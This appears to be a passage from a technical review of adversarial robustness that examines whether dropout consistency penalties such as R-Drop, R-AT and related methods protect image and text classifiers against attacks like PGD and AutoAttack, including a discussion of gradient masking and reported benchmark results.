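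*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a theoretical argument that stability under dropout could give stability under attack. It splits a network's output into effects that depend on groups of inputs acting together, and it links attacks to the effects that need large groups. Dropping inputs at random removes these effects from the average output. For example, if half of 100 inputs are dropped, no effect that needs more than 50 inputs at once can remain. However, this argument applies to a network running with masked inputs, whereas R-Drop and ELD predict with the full model.

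### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier is simple enough to check the hope by hand. Let its score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with a positive score meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". Apply dropout to the inputs with a keep probability of one half, so that each term becomes either 0 or $2w_ix_i$. An L-infinity attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. Then

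$$\text{mask variance}=\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2,\qquad \text{largest shift under attack}=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

The mask variance depends on the size of the features, but the attack's effect depends only on the weights. Compare a classifier A that uses one large feature with a classifier B that uses 100 small ones:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1, with value 1 | 100, each with value 0.01 |
| Weight on each feature | 1 | 1 |
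| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Mask variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| R-Drop penalty (score for "dog" fixed at 0) | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Largest shift at $\epsilon=0.02$ | 0.02 | 2 |
| Score under attack | 0.98 | −1 |

B is far more stable than A under dropout, but the attack reverses B's decision and barely affects A. Dropout removes B's features independently, so the effects of the removals mostly average out. Random changes of ±0.02 to the features would also average out, typically shifting B's score by only 0.2. The attacker pushes all 100 features in the same direction, so the effects add up. B has the same weakness as the classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example, which relied on many weak features.

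A consistency penalty can even steer training towards B. Suppose a classifier has all 101 features available and must keep its score at 1. The mask variance is smallest when every feature contributes equally, which requires a weight of 0.0099 on the large feature and 0.99 on each small one. The attack can then shift the score by 1.98. Putting all the weight on the large feature would instead minimise the attack's effect, limiting the shift to 0.02.

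Stability under dropout and stability under attack sometimes go together. With two features of value 1, the weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) both give a score of 1. The second pair reduces the mask variance from 13 to 0.5 and the largest change an attack can make to the score from $5\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. A penalty on mask variance helps against attacks here because it discourages large weights that cancel each other.

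The example therefore disproves the general claim that stability under dropout implies stability under attack, but it does not show that R-Drop makes deep networks more fragile. Deep networks learn their own features and usually apply dropout to hidden units, and how far an attack can move those units depends on the layers below. The penalty doesn't measure this, because it compares sub-models only on unaltered training inputs. Still, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, so B's weakness may well carry over to deep networks. The theory of group effects gives no reason to expect protection from this weakness, since a linear classifier has no effects that depend on several inputs acting together.

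### Dropout without a penalty

Experiments mostly suggest that ordinary dropout does not make networks more robust to attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that dropout does not significantly reduce vulnerability. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) also finds no significant gain for networks with ordinary training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to zero under PGD, with or without dropout.

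Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, tested dropout on a ResNet-20 that classified 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An FGSM attack reduced its accuracy to 66.3% when the attacker could change each pixel value by one level out of 255, and to 56.4% with two levels. They then trained more copies with various dropout rates and found that dropout did not make the network more robust, whether it was on or off during the attack.

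Weak attacks can make dropout look better than it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network predicts the wrong class that the attacker chose. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Data and attack | Undefended | Dropout in training only | Dropout in training and at test time |
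|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 32.48 | 15.87 | 13.89 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 40.67 | 22.74 | 16.44 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 91.89 | 90.67 | 26.78 |
| MNIST, C&W | 100 | 100 | 13.89 |

Dropout during training roughly halved the success of single-step FGSM but barely reduced the success of two stronger attacks, JSMA and C&W. JSMA repeatedly picks the most influential pixels and changes them. C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen class.

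Results on text are no better. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) attacks LSTM classifiers by changing words. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.5 improved test accuracy, but the attack succeeded more often. The paper's explanation is that the attack exploits unnecessary features, which dropout does not stop the network from learning.

Changing what the network drops may help more. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) tests a form of dropout meant to make networks rely more on shape. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it improved robustness to small PGD perturbations but failed against large ones. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains classifiers on images with most of the pixels missing. It reports better robustness on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs against L0 (number of changed pixels), L2 and L-infinity attacks, with slightly lower clean accuracy.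 All pixels share the same range of values, so this setting may be closer to the case with two equal features, where stability under dropout and stability under attack go together.

### R-Drop on adversarial text

Liang and colleagues did not test R-Drop under attack, and ELD and fraternal dropout appear to have no published results under attack. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) provide the best available test of R-Drop in *ROSE*, where they used it as a baseline for their own defence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four GLUE tasks and tested it on the ordinary texts and on AdvGLUE, which contains adversarial versions of GLUE texts.

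The first-order version of the ROSE defence uses R-Drop's KL divergence to choose which weights to update. It measures how strongly the divergence between the outputs of two dropout passes depends on each weight, then updates only the least sensitive weights. The update uses only the classification loss, so ROSE never trains the two outputs to agree.

Jiang and colleagues also combined the two methods, selecting weights as in ROSE but updating them with R-Drop's full loss. Another baseline, FreeLB, is a form of adversarial training that alters the numerical vectors representing words. Each figure below is an average calculated from the scores on the four tasks, and each score is a mean over five runs.

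| Training | Base, GLUE | Base, AdvGLUE | Large, GLUE | Large, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.2 | 24.8 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| R-Drop | 90.1 | 31.4 | 92.4 | 55.2 |
| FreeLB | 89.6 | 37.1 | 92.7 | 59.2 |
| First-order ROSE | 88.7 | 40.4 | 91.4 | 63.2 |
| First-order ROSE with R-Drop's loss | 89.2 | 37.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |

R-Drop raised accuracy on adversarial text by 6.6 points with RoBERTa-base, but made almost no difference with RoBERTa-large. Most of the gain with the smaller model came from one task, QQP, in which the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy there rose from 19.5% to 37.4%, while the other three tasks gained between 1.5 and 3.8 points. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on RTE and 4.2 on QQP but fell by 2.7 on SST-2 and 7.4 on QNLI. FreeLB did better than R-Drop on all four adversarial tasks with both models.

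The last two rows of the table are the most direct evidence on the penalty itself, because they differ mainly in whether the update includes R-Drop's KL term. Adding the term raised accuracy on ordinary text by 0.4 points with the smaller model and 0.8 with the larger, but lowered accuracy on adversarial text by 2.8 and 4.6 points. But Jiang and colleagues mostly reused the settings they had tuned for ROSE alone, so the combination might do better with its own tuning.

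AdvGLUE is also a fairly lenient test of R-Drop, because its texts were designed to fool other models. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) describes attacks on models including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, followed by human checks. For most attack methods, these checks removed more than 85% of the generated texts because they had changed meaning or become ambiguous. However, a text that fools one model may not fool another that is just as vulnerable to attacks designed for it, so R-Drop's gains on AdvGLUE may partly reflect that its errors differ from those of the attacked models. Attacking the R-Drop models themselves would settle this.

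### R-Drop on adversarial images

*Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for images that is closely related to R-Drop. The method trains the output distributions of different sub-models to match, and the paper reports that this improves adversarial robustness. The value of such a gain depends on the attack, and R-Drop's only published result under PGD shows why.

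That result comes from Baig and colleagues, who tested R-Drop as a baseline for AttentionDrop. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 93.5 | 43.1 | 4.5 |
| R-Drop | 94.1 | 45.7 | 3.8 |
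| AttentionDrop, hard masking | 94.5 | 47.2 | 3.2 |
| AttentionDrop with consistency penalty | 94.8 | 48.2 | 2.9 |

R-Drop's reported gain over dropout is 2.6 points of robust accuracy, but 43.1% is far too high for a network with ordinary training under a strong attack. In *DDDM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 200 steps of PGD at the same limit against an ordinary VGG16, and its accuracy fell from 89.71% to 5.24%. Vision transformers, the type of network that Baig and colleagues used, are also vulnerable to strong attacks. Those tested in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) kept 24% to 33% accuracy under FGSM on photographs from 100 classes, but less than 10% under PGD.

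Baig and colleagues do not mention adversarial training. Their calibration errors are identical in the clean and adversarial results, which suggests that both came from the same networks. Adversarial training could explain the PGD figures, since *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports robust accuracies of around 49% for a network of similar size. But it would make the clean accuracy hard to explain, because CIFAR-10 networks about that robust usually have a clean accuracy between 80% and 90%, as the results of Mądry and colleagues and of Takahashi and colleagues show.

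A weak attack is the most likely explanation for the 43.1%. Baig and colleagues do not report the number of steps, step size or number of random starts. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested scored higher than 43.1% under single-step FGSM and much lower under PGD, so 43.1% would be unremarkable for an attack with one or a few steps. R-Drop's lead over dropout may be real under that attack, but it is little evidence of robustness to a stronger one. The paper's code also fixes a single random seed, so the lead may come from one run of each method.

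The two AttentionDrop rows have a further problem. The published code for hard masking draws a new random mask every time the network runs and has no option to turn masking off at test time. If Baig and colleagues ran the attack with this code, the network was changing at random while the attacker tried to follow its gradient.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails because it searches in the wrong places, and measured robust accuracy is too high. Vanishing gradients, which Croce and Hein identified in overconfident networks, are one cause, and randomness is another.

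*Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic* (2019) looks for signs of the problem by checking whether single-step or gradient-free attacks do better than iterative gradient attacks. Normally they should not, because many small steps allow a more careful search than one large step, and a useful gradient helps guide that search. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which is gradient-free, partly for this reason.

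If dropout stays on at test time, the gradient depends on the mask. Suppose four masks are equally likely, and the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel value is −1 under three of them and +9 under the fourth. The average gradient is +1.5, so raising the pixel value increases the average loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so if it draws one new mask per step, it lowers the pixel value three times out of four and moves the wrong way. Taking more steps doesn't help, so the attacker has to average the gradients across masks before taking the sign.

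This averaging is called expectation over transformation. An attacker who does it before every step can otherwise run PGD as usual. Dhillon and colleagues derived the same attack for their defence, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops units at test time but usually keeps the most active ones.

The number of dropout masks an attacker must average over depends on how noisy the gradient is. If the gradient's standard deviation for a pixel is ten times its mean, and the noise is roughly normal, one mask gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. An average over 20 masks is wrong 33% of the time, and an average over 400 is wrong 2% of the time. Gradient noise therefore increases the computation an attack needs but does not prevent the attack.

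Defences that randomly transform the input have failed against such attacks. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes how attackers can still find adversarial examples for them by averaging over several trials. *DRIFT* (2025) tests BaRT, which applies random transformations to each image, against attacks adapted to it. On two of the four networks compared, BaRT's accuracy fell below 10% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit.

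### Dropout at test time as a defence

Defensive dropout keeps dropout on at test time to confuse the attacker. Siyue Wang and colleagues first train a network with the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy, then raise the test-time rate as long as the loss of clean accuracy stays acceptable. On MNIST, dropping half the units in one layer at test time reduced the success rate of the C&W attack from 100% to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to 43.33% with a clean accuracy of 77%, whereas stochastic activation pruning reduced the success rate only to 77.78%.

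Siyue Wang and colleagues test their defence against an attacker who knows the network and its dropout rates but computes gradients from randomly sampled sub-models, and they report no averaging over masks. They attribute the defence's success to the high variance of these gradients, which is higher than under stochastic activation pruning. This describes gradient masking, so an attacker who averages gradients over enough masks should regain much of the lost success rate.

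C&W is also unusually easy for a random defence to resist. It seeks the smallest change that works, so its images tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a different dropout mask can easily restore the right answer. PGD uses the whole perturbation limit and can push an image much further. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST tests, a network with a dropout rate of 0.2 in training and 0.6 at test time classified 85.4% of the C&W images correctly in a single random pass, but only 36.4% of the PGD images.

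Chen and colleagues improve on single passes by borrowing the drift-diffusion model from neuroscience, in which the brain collects noisy evidence until it is confident enough to decide. Their system, DDDM, runs the same input through the network repeatedly, with a new random dropout mask each time. After each pass, it updates the probability of every class based on how often the network ranked its top classes in that order on clean training data. It stops when one class reaches a probability of 0.99, or after 25 passes.

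With the same dropout rates for every attack, this gave 89.30% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.76% under the 200-step PGD attack. A single random pass gave 86.88% and 35.87%. Accumulating evidence therefore recovers clean accuracy, but nearly all the apparent robustness comes from the dropout. With rates chosen specifically for PGD, accuracy under attack rose to 68.46%.

These figures probably overstate DDDM's robustness. Random dropout masks obscure the gradient, and 200 steps of PGD don't make up for this if each step follows the gradient from a single mask. Chen and colleagues list the perturbation limit and number of steps for PGD but don't mention averaging over masks. They criticise earlier defences for relying on obfuscated gradients and call their own independent of the type of attack, but its random masks have the same effect on gradients.

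The DDDM result on text is even harder to take at face value. Under TextBugger, an attack that changes characters and words, an ordinary LSTM classified 1.7% of film reviews correctly. A single pass with dropout scored 22.10%, and DDDM scored 86.75%. If single passes are right 22% of the time, a majority vote among them can be right on at most about 44% of the reviews. DDDM weights its votes, but the jump to 86.75% still suggests that many attacks stopped as soon as one random mask produced a wrong answer, leaving texts that the model still classified correctly under most masks.

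R-Drop and fraternal dropout may work against this kind of defence, which depends on differences between the sub-models. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that dropout added so little robustness in their tests because dropout training already makes all the masks behave alike. A consistency penalty makes them behave even more alike. A network trained with R-Drop should therefore lose less clean accuracy when dropout stays on at test time, but it may also confuse the attacker less. The second effect is less certain, because sub-models can agree on their outputs for an image and still have different gradients.

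## Adding consistency penalties to adversarial training

R-Drop compares sub-models only on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training supplies altered ones, and the two methods combine easily. Let $x'$ be an altered copy of $x$ within the allowed limit, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the output distributions of two sub-models. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac12\Big[\log P_1(y\mid x')+\log P_2(y\mid x')\Big]+\alpha\,D\big(P_1(\cdot\mid x'),\,P_2(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

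where $D$ measures disagreement, for instance by R-Drop's two-way KL divergence. The second sub-model needs little extra computation. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD already runs the network forward and backward eleven times per update, ten times to find $x'$ and once to change the weights, so a second mask makes it twelve.

A penalty can also compare other pairs of outputs:

- Mask with mask: two sub-models receive the same altered input. Ni, Li and Kao (2022), in *R-AT*, use this pair for language tasks.
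- Clean with adversarial: the penalty compares the outputs for the original and the altered input. TRADES works this way, and so do Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*.
- One augmented copy with another: the trainer crops, flips or recolours an image in two random ways and attacks both versions. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the two results.
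- The start of an attack with its end: Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, compare the output before the attack's gradient steps with the output after them.

The choice matters because sub-models can agree on an adversarial input and all misclassify it. The earlier linear classifiers, A with one large feature and B with 100 small ones, are an example. The attack lowers A's score for "cat" from 1 to 0.98 and B's from 1 to −1.

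| On the altered photograph | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's answer | Cat | Dog |
| Average cross-entropy of the sub-models | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Mask with mask (two-way KL) | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Clean with adversarial (KL, full model) | 0.00004 | 0.46 |

B's sub-models agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer, so only the cross-entropy penalises B. B has the lower combined loss if $\alpha$ is above about 4.9. The clean-with-adversarial penalty ranks the two classifiers correctly.

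### R-AT

R-AT alters a text's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Run the original text through the network under a random dropout mask, and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embeddings.
2. Move the embeddings a fixed distance along the gradient, by $\delta=\epsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Run the altered embeddings through the network twice, each time with a new mask.
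4. Add the cross-entropy on the original text, the average cross-entropy of the two altered passes, and $\alpha$ times their two-way KL divergence.
5. Update the weights to reduce the total.

The attack takes one gradient step, so it is closer to FGSM than to PGD. The gradient comes from a third sub-model, not from the two that then classify the adversarial example. Compared with ordinary single-step adversarial training, R-AT adds one forward pass and no backward pass.

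Ni and colleagues separated the components' effects on three networks without pre-training: BiLSTM (recurrent), TextCNN (convolutional) and TextHAN (recurrent with attention). The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four datasets of film reviews, news and other texts in English and Chinese.

| Training | BiLSTM | TextCNN | TextHAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 70.68 | 72.15 | 73.40 |
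| R-Drop | 71.20 | 72.39 | 73.35 |
| Adversarial training | 71.31 | 72.44 | 73.68 |
| R-AT without the KL term | 71.60 | 72.82 | 73.96 |
| R-AT | 72.95 | 73.14 | 74.52 |

The KL term adds 1.35, 0.32 and 0.56 points. More than half of the BiLSTM gain comes from a single Chinese dataset with 119 topics. Adding a third altered pass per step made no clear difference on the film reviews.

On the GLUE development sets, R-AT raised the average score from 84.4 to 85.1 for RoBERTa-base and from 80.5 to 81.4 for ALBERT-base. Ni and colleagues report a rise from 81.0 to 82.9 for BERT-base, but the baseline's individual scores average 81.8, so the gain is about 1.1 points. They took all three baselines from earlier papers. On the GLUE test sets, R-AT scored 79.6 with BERT-base, compared with 79.4 for FreeLB, which uses a multi-step attack.

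All of these figures measure accuracy on ordinary text. The paper describes models trained with R-AT as more robust but does not test any of them against attacks. The closest evidence is discouraging, because accuracy on adversarial text fell when Jiang and colleagues added R-Drop's KL term to their ROSE defence. But ROSE does not train on altered inputs, so R-AT could behave differently.

Ni and colleagues also argue that R-AT reduces the inference gap. Their proof covers one output unit fed by three hidden units, with dropout removing one of them. They reason that if all three sub-models give the same output, the hidden units must contribute equally, so the full model gives that output too. The argument holds only when dropout acts on the last hidden layer, as the tent example shows.

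### Two augmented copies of an image

Tack and colleagues set out to prevent robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy that often sets in partway through adversarial training. They first found that more varied augmentation prevents much of it. Their augmentation policy, AutoAugment, combines crops and flips with other changes, such as shifts in colour. They then added a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the outputs for two attacked copies:

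$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\frac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, $\ln 2$. Tack and colleagues sharpen the outputs with a temperature of 0.5 before comparing them, because adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident.

They compare attacked copies because the direction of a successful attack carries information about the image. Of the attacked images that their network misclassified, 77% were assigned to the class it had ranked second for the original image. The penalty trains the network to make the same pattern of likely mistakes on both copies.

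The headline gain is large. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had 44.86% accuracy under 100-step PGD at the end of training, and 56.38% with the new method. Most of the difference comes from the augmentation:

| Training | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, crops and flips only | 84.57 | 44.86 |
| With AutoAugment | 85.41 | 55.18 |
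| With AutoAugment and the penalty on attacked copies | 86.45 | 56.38 |
| With AutoAugment and a penalty on unaltered copies | 88.01 | 53.11 |

The penalty on attacked copies adds 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Applying the same measure of disagreement before the attack (last row) raises clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowers robust accuracy by 2.1. The original R-Drop also penalises disagreement on unaltered inputs, so adding it unchanged to adversarial training might have the same effect. This is an inference, because the experiments used augmented copies and no dropout masks.

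Comparing networks at the end of training also overstates the benefit of the penalty, because a trainer can stop earlier. At the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, the network trained with only crops and flips had 47.63% accuracy under AutoAttack and the full method had 49.05%, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 8.1 at the end of training. With TRADES as the base method, the best checkpoint was slightly worse with the penalty (49.01%) than without it (49.32%).

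Attacking two copies doubles the computation in each training step. When Tack and colleagues halved the number of epochs to compensate, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.07 points.

### Clean outputs as the target

Zhang and colleagues address robust overfitting by using a version of the network itself as a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

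The penalty is the squared distance between the student's probabilities on the altered image and the teacher's probabilities on the original. After training, the teacher is the network to use. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test images shrank from 42 points to 17. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.96% to 50.75%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same (83.62% and 83.56%). On SVHN, the method raised clean accuracy from 88.96% to 91.67% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.41% to 50.71%.

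An ablation suggests that the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in overfitting. Without the averaged weights, the gap was just as small and robust accuracy was only slightly lower for most of training.

Results were mixed on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The method improved TRADES on both measures, but it lowered the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 86.84% to 84.52% while raising AutoAttack accuracy from 51.56% to 53.46%. This network had a dropout rate of 0.3, so the student and teacher may have differed in their masks as well as their inputs. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether dropout was on in the teacher, or separate the effect of the masks from that of the inputs.

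### The start and end of an attack

Liu and Ojha work with fast adversarial training, which saves computation by taking only one or two gradient steps per attack. Their baseline, FGSM-PGK, penalises the squared distance between the outputs at the attack's starting point and end point. RegMix replaces this with both directions of the KL divergence, weighted unequally. On CIFAR-10, the term that treats the output at the starting point as the target has a weight of 50, and the other has a weight of 20. A second version also pulls the output at the end point towards the output for the original image.

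| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (FGSM-PGK) | 81.58 | 56.08 | 49.51 |
| Weighted two-way KL | 81.43 | 56.88 | 49.73 |
| Weighted two-way KL with the clean term | 80.08 | 57.46 | 49.86 |

The second version gains 1.4 points under PGD but only 0.35 under AutoAttack, and it loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy. Liu and Ojha don't report how much results vary between runs, so the AutoAttack gains could be due to chance.

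RegMix had a clearer advantage with a WideResNet-34-10. The baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.36% at its best checkpoint to 40.25% at the end of training, whereas the second version of RegMix stayed at 53.04%. Its clean accuracy was 83.43%, also higher than the baseline's best of 81.27%.

### KL divergence under attack

R-Drop's case for KL divergence rests on ordinary accuracy, mostly in translation. Under attack, the most worrying result comes from Tack and colleagues, who tried several measures of disagreement between augmented copies with TRADES as the base method:

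| Measure of disagreement | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.87 | 50.83 | 46.32 |
| Squared distance | 83.05 | 54.32 | 47.30 |
| KL divergence, one direction | 82.70 | 53.58 | 43.25 |
| JS divergence | 83.63 | 55.00 | 47.68 |

The KL penalty raises accuracy by almost three points under PGD but lowers it by three under AutoAttack. The network trained with it gave its predicted class an average probability of only 0.37 on clean images, compared with more than 0.56 for the other networks. Tack and colleagues suspect that this low confidence makes a network vulnerable to AutoAttack.

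A small calculation shows how KL divergence could push confidence down. Suppose two outputs disagree about a photograph, one favouring "cat" and the other "dog" by the same margin:

| Measure | Probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | Probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.081 | 4.50 | 56 |
| JS divergence | 0.020 | 0.64 | 32 |
| Squared distance | 0.080 | 1.92 | 24 |

All three measures penalise disagreement more when the predictions are confident, but KL divergence does so most steeply. A network that cannot make its outputs agree can therefore greatly reduce a KL penalty by making all its predictions less confident.

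Low confidence may also weaken PGD. When the correct class has a probability of 0.37 and the rest is spread over nine others, the cross-entropy gradient points partly towards each of the nine. AutoAttack includes a loss that compares the correct class with only the highest-scoring wrong class, and this comparison determines whether the input is misclassified.

The test did not compare the measures equally, because the formulas apply the sharpening temperature only to the JS penalty. However, in a separate test with standard adversarial training, sharpening changed PGD accuracy by only 0.6 points. The version without a penalty also used weaker augmentation, but TRADES alone with AutoAugment scored 46.03% under AutoAttack, so the KL penalty still reduced robust accuracy.

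Other comparisons do not show that KL divergence is always worse:

- Zhang and colleagues found squared distance slightly better than KL divergence under ten-step PGD, with a smaller gap between training and test images. In an earlier experiment without the averaged teacher, squared distance also gave the lowest clean accuracy.
- In RegMix, two-way KL was slightly better than squared distance, even under AutoAttack.
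- With R-AT's BiLSTM, two-way KL averaged 72.95% on ordinary text and JS divergence 72.93%. Squared distance got 72.30% and one-way KL 72.25%.

Symmetry may be part of the explanation, since one-way KL did badly in two of these studies and two-way KL did well in both of its tests. R-Drop uses the two-way form, so the result of Tack and colleagues is not direct evidence against it. But in the photograph example the KL divergence is equal in both directions, so the two-way form penalises confident disagreement just as steeply. None of the image experiments compares dropout masks, so any lesson for R-Drop is inferred from related methods. This indirect evidence suggests that JS divergence is the safer choice for a dropout penalty in adversarial training, because it did about as well as two-way KL on text and better than the alternatives under AutoAttack.

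### The case for disagreement

Research on ensembles pursues the opposite aim. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and an image that fools one often fools the others too. Many ensemble defences therefore train the networks to differ. In 2023, Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, used dropout for this purpose in an ensemble of three ResNet-18s:

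1. Group the active units in each network's last hidden layer by the strength of their activation.
2. Count the units in each group across all three networks.
3. Assign one of the three largest groups to each network as its priority.
4. Keep units near a network's priority with a probability close to 1, and those far from it with a probability as low as 0.13.

Each network therefore learns to rely on a different set of features. Without adversarial training, the ensemble had 95.83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.50% under PGD with a limit of 0.04 (about 10/255), compared with 95.48% and 0.37% for three independently trained networks. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67.36% to 64.17%, while accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.02 rose from 5.30% to 25.34%.

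These gains may come partly from gradient masking. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the gradient of the new ensemble's loss was about two million times smaller than the baseline's. Wu and colleagues count this as smoothness, but such tiny gradients can also leave PGD without a usable direction, and they did not run AutoAttack. Some of their other results suggest that the ensemble is more robust. PGD still did more damage than single-step FGSM, as expected when gradients are useful. On CIFAR-100, the new ensemble was also more accurate than the baseline on adversarial images built to fool other networks (65.14% vs. 40.31%), and such attacks do not need the ensemble's gradients.

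Using different features in each network can give an ensemble little protection against an attacker who targets all the networks at once. Suppose three linear networks each add up 100 features, and an attacker can change every feature by $\epsilon$. If all three use the same features, the attacker can shift each score, and therefore the average, by $100\epsilon$. If each uses its own 100 features, the attacker can change all 300 and still shift the average by $100\epsilon$. Different features do help against transferred attacks, because an image built to fool only the first network leaves the other two unaffected when their features do not overlap.

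Disagreement between networks helps against attacks when the defence combines their predictions and the attacker has access to only some of them. R-Drop trains sub-models to agree, but they share their weights and the full model makes the prediction alone. Their agreement therefore loses little protection, unless dropout stays on at test time.

The two approaches might work together, with agreement between the sub-models of each network and disagreement between the networks. Wu and colleagues combined their ensemble with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under PGD at 0.04 was 27.52%, compared with 15.69% for adversarial training alone. They don't report clean accuracy for these networks, so any drop in it is unknown.

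### Dropout that fades out

Dropout can also help adversarial training without any penalty on disagreement. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* examines why networks trained on FGSM examples fail against PGD. It tracks the ratio of the loss on altered images to the loss on the originals. During PGD training on MNIST, this ratio rises and then levels off, but during FGSM training it rises and then falls quickly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, the FGSM perturbations make the images easier to classify, so the network is no longer training on adversarial examples. The paper attributes this to overfitting on FGSM examples early in training.

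Dropout in its usual place, after the fully connected layers, did not solve the problem. Dropout after every nonlinear layer did, and on MNIST a constant drop rate of 0.4 gave the best robustness. Since the best rate varies between networks, the paper starts with a high rate $P_d$ and lowers it steadily:

$$\text{drop rate}=\max\Big(0,\;P_d\Big(1-\frac{t}{r_d\,t_{\max}}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the update number, $t_{\max}$ is the total number of updates, and $r_d$ is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. The paper reports robustness comparable to that of multi-step adversarial training, with much less computation during training.

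The schedule also eliminates the inference gap, a benefit the paper does not discuss. Once the drop rate reaches zero, the sub-model and the full model are the same network. If $r_d$ is one half, the second half of training attacks and updates the network that will make the predictions, which R-AT and the combined loss never do. A mask-with-mask penalty would also fade out on this schedule, because two passes without dropout always agree.

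### Where the balance fails

The next table compares the penalties on clean and robust accuracy. Arrows go from the result without the penalty to the result with it, except for RegMix, where they go from the old penalty to the new one. The image results are for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, and all but the ensemble's use the 8/255 limit. The results for the augmented copies come from the checkpoints with the best PGD accuracy. The harmonic means are calculated from the clean and robust accuracies.

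| Method | Attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AT's KL term, BiLSTM on text | None | 71.60 → 72.95 | – | – |
| Augmented copies, standard adversarial training | AutoAttack | 83.43 → 85.25 | 47.63 → 49.05 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Augmented copies, TRADES | AutoAttack | 82.13 → 83.55 | 49.32 → 49.01 | 61.6 → 61.8 |
| Averaged teacher, standard adversarial training | AutoAttack | 83.62 → 83.56 | 46.96 → 50.75 | 60.1 → 63.1 |
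| Averaged teacher, TRADES | AutoAttack | 82.69 → 82.36 | 49.57 → 51.16 | 62.0 → 63.1 |
| RegMix, two-way KL | AutoAttack | 81.58 → 81.43 | 49.51 → 49.73 | 61.6 → 61.7 |
| RegMix, with the clean term | AutoAttack | 81.58 → 80.08 | 49.51 → 49.86 | 61.6 → 61.5 |
| Ensemble with differing networks | PGD, limit 0.04 | 95.48 → 95.83 | 0.37 → 27.50 | 0.7 → 42.7 |

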